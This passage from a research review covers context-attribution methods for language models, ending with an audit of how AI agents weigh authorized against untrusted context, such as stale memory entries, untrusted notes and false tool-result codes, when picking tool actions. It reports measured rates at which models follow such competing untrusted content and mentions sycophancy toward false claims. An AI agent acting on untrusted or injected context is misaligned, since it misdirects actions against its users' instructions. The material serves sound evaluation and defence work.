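Other questions required following a chain of three records, in which the first two each pointed to the next and the last held the answer. In the full context, the model needed all three to know which value to pick. But when Allchin hid the first two, the models often copied the only value they could still see, and in those cases the last record alone was sufficient. Such guessing on a sparse prompt makes the evidence needed for the task look smaller than it is.

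Allchin then trained small programs to select three blocks and hide the other 29. Programs trained on causal evidence sets preserved at least 99% accuracy on the chain questions. Those trained to imitate the language model's attention preserved between 36% and 98%, depending on the model's training run, and often missed the middle record of the chain.

The method failed on aggregation questions, which ask how many records belong to a given family. With all 32 blocks visible, the models answered about 90% correctly. When Allchin kept up to 16 blocks, choosing the relevant records first, accuracy was no better than chance, even when every record to be counted was still visible.

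Those records contain all the evidence needed to answer the question, but they were not enough for the model. The model may spread its counting over blocks that hold no relevant records, or it may have learned to count with 32 visible blocks and be unable to adjust to fewer. In either case, a developer can't safely shorten the prompt just by keeping every relevant fact.

A small part of the evidence can also produce correct answers more reliably than all of it. When some facts in the context were out of date, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, gave the current value only 56% of the time with all the records present, but at least 98% of the time when a program kept just two. The outdated records often led the model to a wrong answer. Allchin defines sufficiency by the correct answer instead of the model's original answer, so a subset can count as sufficient even if the model often answers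 incorrectly with the full context.

### Predicting human choices without instructions

Researchers in psychology disagree about what a model has learned if it still predicts well from part of the prompt. Centaur is a 70-billion-parameter language model trained to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. Each prompt contains the task instructions and a record of what one participant saw, chose and was told after each choice.

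In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu reported that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when only the past choices remained in the prompt. A later critique, described in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, also argued that Centaur had learned statistical shortcuts instead of using the meaning of the questions. It found that removing the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly. Each critique covered only four experiments.

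Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test with eight smaller models trained on the same data. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived after they removed part of the prompt:

R = (ln k − L_short) / (ln k − L_complete)

Here k is the number of options, and L is the average negative log-probability of the participants' choices. A lower L means better predictions. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives Centaur's L as 0.51 on a learning task with changing rewards. With two options, guessing would give an L of ln 2, or 0.69. If a shorter prompt raised Centaur's L to 0.60, R would be about one half.

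These are the averages over 27 experiments:

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without the instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders for what participants saw and were told, with minimal instructions | −0.12 |
| Past choices, with minimal instructions | −0.26 |

The first removal confirms that the models can do well without the instructions, but the record often makes the task clear on its own. In one experiment, it consists of lines such as "You see a small white triangle. You press R. The correct category is R." A few such lines show that the task is to sort shapes, so the instructions partly repeat what is in the record. The high score without them therefore doesn't show that a model ignores them when they are present.

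The placeholders are a stronger test of the claim that the models use only past choices. They keep the layout of each trial but replace details with words such as "a shape". This change made the predictions worse than guessing, though it should have had little effect if the models ignored the details. Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to the missing content.

That percentage is probably too precise. A model with no useful information could still score zero by giving every option the same probability. A negative score means the model gave the wrong options high probability, perhaps because its training data had no such placeholders. To find out how much the past choices alone can predict, researchers would need to train a new model on them, as in a partial-input baseline.

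The findings conflict less than they seem to. Oh and Gobet confirm that past choices were enough for good predictions in two of the experiments Xie and Zhu tested, but this doesn't hold on average across 27 experiments. They also point out that even a model that uses all the right information could predict people's choices without reproducing how people make them.

### Deleting a citation and keeping it alone

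Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) combine both tests in *SelfCite*, a method for improving the citations that language models attach to their statements. For each statement, the program deletes the cited sentences from the context and measures how much the statement's log-probability falls. It also keeps only the cited sentences and measures how much of the original log-probability remains. If E is the cited text and N is the full context, the two rewards are

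- deletion reward: v(N) − v(N without E)
- keep-alone reward: v(E) − v(N)

Because v(N) cancels, the total is v(E) − v(N without E), which compares the cited text with all the text the model did not cite. The program can generate several possible citations and choose the one with the highest total, or use the totals to train the model to cite better. On LongBench-Cite, a test of citations in long documents, the method raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness by up to 5.3 points.

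The footbridge probabilities give these rewards for the answer "1931":

| Cited passages | Deletion reward | Keep-alone reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.47 | −1.39 | −0.92 |
| C | 1.39 | −0.47 | 0.92 |
| A, B and C | 2.77 | 0.00 | 2.77 |

The guidebook scores higher than the other two passages together, which makes sense because it states the year directly. Citing all three passages scores highest, so the method also has to limit how much text a model can cite.

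Each test catches a problem the other misses. A citation to one of two identical passages passes the keep-alone test but fails the deletion test, because the copy remains. A citation to half of a two-step calculation passes the deletion test but fails the keep-alone test, because the other half is missing. If a citation passes both, the cited text is enough by itself and the rest of the context is not, which rules out a second sufficient set made up entirely of uncited text. The footbridge prompt has two sufficient sets that don't overlap, C and the pair A and B, so neither can pass both tests when answers are counted only as given or not given.

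Passing both tests still doesn't identify exactly what the model used. In the library prompt, the model needs passage C and either A or B. A citation to A and C passes both tests because the model can answer from those two passages but not from B alone. A citation to B and C also passes. Deleting only A would show that the model doesn't need it, and finding every citation that passes would show that B can replace it.

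## What did an exhaustive comparison on AI agents find?

With only eight factors, a tester can run all 256 subset prompts and compare sparse and near-complete prompts on the same data. Liao and colleagues did this for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, and fills in the details. They asked whether an agent's choice of action depends on whether a piece of context comes from an authorized source, one allowed to settle the matter.

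Suppose a user asks an agent to send a contract to Alice. The prompt contains Alice's address from a trusted directory, an out-of-date address from the agent's memory, and an untrusted note that names someone else. The agent may choose the right address from this prompt but follow the note if the directory lookup fails. A test that checks only the final action would miss this weakness.

### Tasks, targets and labels

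Liao and colleagues wrote 250 of the audit's 450 tasks and adapted the rest from two benchmarks, Tau2 and BFCL. The instructions, the list of tools and the output format form the task frame, and the remaining context consists of eight factors. The three targets in each task are the name of the correct tool and the correct values of two of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email.

Every factor gets a separate label for each target:

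- A valid factor comes from an authorized source and supports the target.
- An invalid factor comes from an unauthorized source and offers a specific alternative to the target.
- All other factors are neutral, including unauthorized ones that happen to support the target.

The out-of-date address is therefore invalid for the recipient but neutral for the choice of the email tool. On average, a target has about one invalid factor and just over two valid ones.

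The value function v is the sum of the log-odds (logits) of the target's tokens. Liao and colleagues computed it for every subset prompt with four open models from 2024 and 2025: two sizes of Qwen3, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B. This produced about 1.38 million scores.

### Three summaries of the same scores

From these scores they computed Harsanyi dividends (from the empty subset), Shapley interactions (averaged over the other factors) and full-context effects (from the complete prompt). They describe the last calculation in words, as the dividend formula applied to deletions. Written out for a group of factors B, that is

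d(B) = Σ (−1)^(|B|−|T|) v(N without T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of B. Counting deletions in this way reverses the usual sign for single factors and triples, but not for pairs.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, put a minus sign in front of the whole sum. This gives single factors the usual leave-one-out sign but reverses the sign for pairs. They also apply the formula only to the part of the score they assign to OR interactions, while Liao and colleagues apply it to the whole score. Neither version rescales the result. The sign difference doesn't affect the audit, which uses only absolute values.

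For each target and summary, Liao and colleagues kept the 50 strongest interactions among the 92 possible groups of one, two or three factors. They measured how much of the total strength came from interactions involving invalid factors.

### How much would chance produce?

Larger groups are more likely to contain an invalid factor just because they have more members. If two of the eight factors are invalid, a random pair contains at least one of them 46% of the time (13 of 28 pairs), and a random triple does so 64% of the time (36 of 56). With one invalid factor, the figures are 25% and 37.5%. A high raw share is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on unauthorized context.

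The legal audit by Chen and colleagues, which inspired this one, shows that raw counts can mislead. Legal experts and volunteers sorted phrases from criminal cases into relevant, irrelevant and forbidden ones. A forbidden phrase might, for example, describe another person's actions. The study reports that over half of the models' interactions were clearly unreasonable or incorrect. An AND interaction counts as unreliable if it contains any forbidden phrase or no relevant one. In the study's first example, which has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases, 69% of all possible pairs and 83% of all triples are unreliable by this definition, so choosing groups at random would also have produced mostly unreliable ones.

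Liao and colleagues correct for this by shuffling each target's labels among its eight factors 500 times and recomputing the share each time. The average is the chance baseline, and the excess is the observed share minus this baseline. They report it for two kinds of share:

- The any-invalid share counts an interaction's full strength if at least one member is invalid. The difference from its baseline is the any excess.
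- The fractional share counts strength in proportion to the number of invalid members, so a triple with one invalid factor counts for a third. The difference from its baseline is the fractional excess.

Suppose an invalid factor has a strength of 1 alone, 3 when paired with a valid factor, and 3 in a triple with two valid factors. A valid factor alone also has a strength of 3. The any-invalid share is (1 + 3 + 3)/10, or 0.7, and the fractional share is (1 + 1.5 + 1)/10, or 0.35.

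Fractional shares also have a simpler baseline. If one of eight factors is invalid, its share of the strength under random labels averages one eighth, whatever the group sizes. The baseline for the any-invalid share depends on how many pairs and triples are among the strongest 50, so it differs between the three summaries.

### Excess at the two ends

These are averages over twelve runs, one for each combination of the four models and three sets of tasks. The last column comes from a separate check on 300 targets with new labels.

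| Summary | Any-invalid share | Chance baseline | Any excess | Fractional excess | Fractional excess, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the empty subset | 0.341 | 0.283 | +0.058 | +0.027 | +0.020 |
| Shapley average | 0.333 | 0.262 | +0.071 | +0.027 | +0.012 |
| From the complete prompt | 0.309 | 0.297 | +0.012 | −0.004 | −0.013 |

Even where invalid factors have a larger share of the interaction strength than expected by chance, the excess is small. A fractional excess of 0.027 means they had about 15% of the strength instead of the expected 13%.

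The fractional excess was positive in all twelve runs for the Shapley average, but in only three or four for the complete prompt, depending on how many interactions the researchers kept. The "any" excess from the empty subset was between 0.058 and 0.073 in ten runs, but only 0.017 and 0.020 when Mistral worked on the two adapted sets of tasks.

A fractional excess near zero at the complete prompt means that the invalid factors' share of the interaction strength is about what an average factor would have, so they can still have an effect there. In a separate comparison, removing the invalid factors changed a target's score by 2.05 on average, compared with about 1.50 for removing the same number of neutral factors and 21.57 for removing valid ones.

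Three outside annotators relabelled all eight factors for 300 targets without seeing the original labels or the models' scores. They agreed 85% of the time on whether a factor was invalid, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Their consensus matched the original labels for 79% of the factors. With the consensus labels, the any excess was 0.046 from the empty subset, 0.049 for the Shapley average and 0.002 from the complete prompt. The contrast between the empty subset and the complete prompt therefore doesn't depend on the original labels. Its size is less certain, because the Shapley fractional excess was less than half as large as in the main analysis.

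The results also depend on the value function. Using log-probabilities instead of log-odds raised the "any" excess from the empty subset, averaged over all targets, from 0.061 to 0.100. The two versions' rankings of targets by invalid share had a correlation of only 0.63. In a check on 90 targets, replacing removed factors with placeholders instead of deleting them hardly changed the average share (35.3% against 35.8%), but the rankings of individual targets again differed somewhat, with a correlation of 0.76.

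### What can a wrong order number add?

Two of the audit's worked cases suggest why invalid factors stand out in sparse prompts. In one, the target is the order number R-7020. A trusted lookup gives this number, while a neighboring customer's record and a note about a failed exchange both mention R-8120. These are the three strongest dividends that involve an invalid factor:

| Factors | Dividend |
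|---|---|
| Neighboring record and failed exchange | −49.2 |
| Trusted lookup and failed exchange | −49.0 |
| All three | +48.9 |

This is close to the pattern for three interchangeable sources. If any one of them raised the score by 49 and the others then added nothing, each source would have a dividend of +49, each pair −49 and the triple +49. In the other case, about a store credit with a code like CR-4248, the three strongest dividends are +39.4, −37.9 and −36.4.

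A record of the wrong order can raise the score of the right one by showing the model the answer's format. Without any factors, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer consists of an R, a hyphen and four digits. Any factor with an order number shows this format, and the score rises with each token the model can predict. Much of what looks like unauthorized influence in sparse prompts may therefore be help with the format. In the complete prompt, the trusted lookup already shows both the format and the number.

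The audit's shares can't show this because they don't distinguish effects that raise a score from those that lower it. Across all targets, interactions with an invalid member that raised the correct target's score accounted for 18.2% of the total strength, and those that lowered it accounted for 15.8%.

### Authorization or competition?

Unlike most other factors, an invalid factor lacks authority and contains a competing value. To find out which difference produces the excess, Liao and colleagues compared invalid factors with increasingly similar non-invalid ones. An "any" excess of 0.040 remained when they shuffled labels only among factors with the same kind of content, such as identifiers or directives. It fell to 0.009 when they matched each invalid factor with a non-invalid one that also carried a concrete value or other working information.

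In the strictest comparison, the non-invalid factor also competed for the same role where possible. The difference then became −0.018, so the invalid factors were slightly less involved than their counterparts. Liao and colleagues conclude that the subset analysis can locate combinations containing unauthorized competitors, but doesn't separate lack of authority from the competing content.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave the same competing statement a trusted or an untrusted label and scored all 256 subsets with each. Removing the statement from the complete prompt had an effect 1.15 log-odds larger when it carried the trusted label. The label barely changed the results of the subset analysis, where the average difference was 0.000 from the empty subset and 0.009 from the complete prompt.

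Liao and colleagues therefore rely on matched interventions to measure how models respond to authority in the complete prompt, and treat the subset analysis as a secondary diagnostic. They include the subset analysis because a stale address may have no influence when a trusted lookup is present but become influential when the lookup is missing. A single deletion from the complete prompt would not show this.

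### Changing only the source label

The main matched intervention added one statement with a source label to a prompt containing every factor except the invalid ones. Only the label changed between versions, from "TRUSTED_CURRENT" to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL". The statement either supported the correct target or competed with it, and the prompt included a rule about which sources could authorize an action.

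The scores in the table are averages over the four models. The error rates are based on complete actions generated by those four models and a fifth, DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

| Added statement | Source label | Change in target score | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 6.7% |
| Supporting | Trusted | +0.45 | 5.7% |
| Supporting | Untrusted | −0.05 | 6.0% |
| Competing | Trusted | −2.08 | 12.2% |
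| Competing | Untrusted | −1.10 | 9.5% |

The models respond to the label, but an untrusted competing statement still lowers the score about half as much as a trusted one. It also raises the error rate by nearly three percentage points. The 12.2% for trusted competing statements is harder to interpret, because a trusted and current source might legitimately change what the agent should do.

Switching the label changed the chosen tool or value in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% with a supporting one. The gap between these rates ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Qwen3-4B to 8.7 for DeepSeek. With a competing statement, switching the label from trusted to untrusted corrected 4.0% of targets and made 1.2% wrong.

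Liao and colleagues cite the 1.2% as a sign that the models don't discount untrusted statements consistently. But the same change on supporting statements made 1.0% of targets wrong, so some of these errors may come from sensitivity to the label's wording. Comparing two labels that differ in wording but not in authority would show how many do.

Stating the rule about sources also reduced the error rate with an untrusted competing statement, from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of the benefit came from Mistral, whose rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek did not improve. The rule did not make the models much less sensitive to the label. With or without the rule, changing the label changed about 5% of targets with a competing statement.

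### Labels, tools and familiar names

A written label is a simple stand-in for how agents receive information, such as through a tool or from stored memory. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept a false claim fixed and varied its source. Models followed the claim much more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when the user stated it as a belief. But when a user reported that a tool had returned the false answer, most models shifted toward that answer nearly as much as when the tool result itself was in the prompt.

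*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) shows that comparing channels fairly is difficult. Claude Opus 5 had to give an item's color code or abstain, and the prompt contained a false code. The model adopted the false code in 7 of 24 trials when it came in a tool result, and in none of 24 when it came in one of the model's own earlier messages. This apparent advantage for tool results disappeared when Bronder placed a tool result and a plain-text record in the same final message and told the model in advance to inspect both. The model then adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the plain text.

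The first gap doesn't show that tool results have special authority, because the two versions also differed in how clearly they presented the code as something to use. The second experiment can't rule out a small advantage for tool results, since both rates were close to the maximum.

Models can also favor a source for reasons unrelated to permission. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* tested twelve models on tasks such as recommending news and choosing shopping sites, and reports that several consistently preferred particular sources. These preferences could outweigh the content and persisted when the prompt told the models to avoid them. If an audit replaces a well-known trusted source with an obscure untrusted one, it may measure this preference instead of a response to authority.

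### Actions after valid evidence disappears

Liao and colleagues also tested whether unauthorized context affects actions when some of the valid evidence is missing. They compared three prompts: the full prompt, a mixed prompt without one valid factor, and a clean prompt that also lacks all the invalid factors. In one task, the user currently allows two bags, but a stale preference is for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags with the full prompt, four when the current permission was removed, and two again when the stale preference was also removed.

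In 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, the model got the target right with the full and clean prompts but made an error with the mixed one. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 4.1% across the four models. Liao and colleagues stress that they deliberately mixed authorized and unauthorized context in the tasks, so these rates don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

The pattern also doesn't show that invalid factors increase errors overall. With the shortest instructions, Qwen3-4B was wrong in 27.4% of mixed prompts and 27.3% of clean ones. The harmful pattern occurred in 2.2% of these comparisons, so at least 2.1% must have shown the reverse, with a correct target in the mixed prompt and an error in the clean one. The two prompts produced different targets in 24.4% of comparisons. Given the error rates, both targets must have been wrong in most of these. The shortened prompt probably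 no longer determined the answer, so the model used the competing value when it was present and made another guess when it wasn't.

The subset analysis helped predict which targets would change between the mixed and clean prompts. A version of the Shapley share adapted to this test had an AUROC of 0.813, where 0.5 is chance. The size of the change in the target's score did better, at 0.849, and a model that included both reached 0.868. The score change also takes much less computation to measure, so someone who mainly wants to predict changed actions loses little by using it alone.

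### Finding the important factors in longer prompts

Scoring every subset is practical for eight factors, but 16 factors have 65,536 subsets. Computing dividends only for groups of up to three factors takes far fewer prompts: 697 for 16 factors, 5,489 for 32 and 43,745 for 64.

To reduce the number of prompts further, Liao and colleagues compared two screening methods for choosing eight factors to analyze in detail. They tested the methods on prompts with 12 or 16 factors, which they made by adding unrelated material from archived tasks. First-order screening tests each factor alone and keeps the eight with the largest effects. Pairwise screening also tests every pair, so it can find a factor that matters only in combination with another. The prompt counts in the table include the prompts used to analyze the remaining eight factors.

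| Total factors | Screening | Prompts | Invalid factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | First-order | 97 | 81.6% |
| 12 | Pairwise | 135 | 92.0% |
| 16 | First-order | 101 | 78.6% |
| 16 | Pairwise | 193 | 87.8% |

Both methods do better than chance, since choosing eight factors at random would keep 67% of the invalid ones from 12 and 50% from 16. But the added material was clearly marked as belonging to other tasks, which probably made it easier to discard than the old emails and half-relevant records in a real agent's history. Even so, the pairwise screen of 16 factors lost about one invalid factor in eight.

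The screening prompts also contain at most two factors, and the later analysis uses at most three. These methods therefore approximate the dividends from the empty subset, where the audit found invalid factors overrepresented. They can't show which factors matter when only one or two are missing from a 16-factor prompt.
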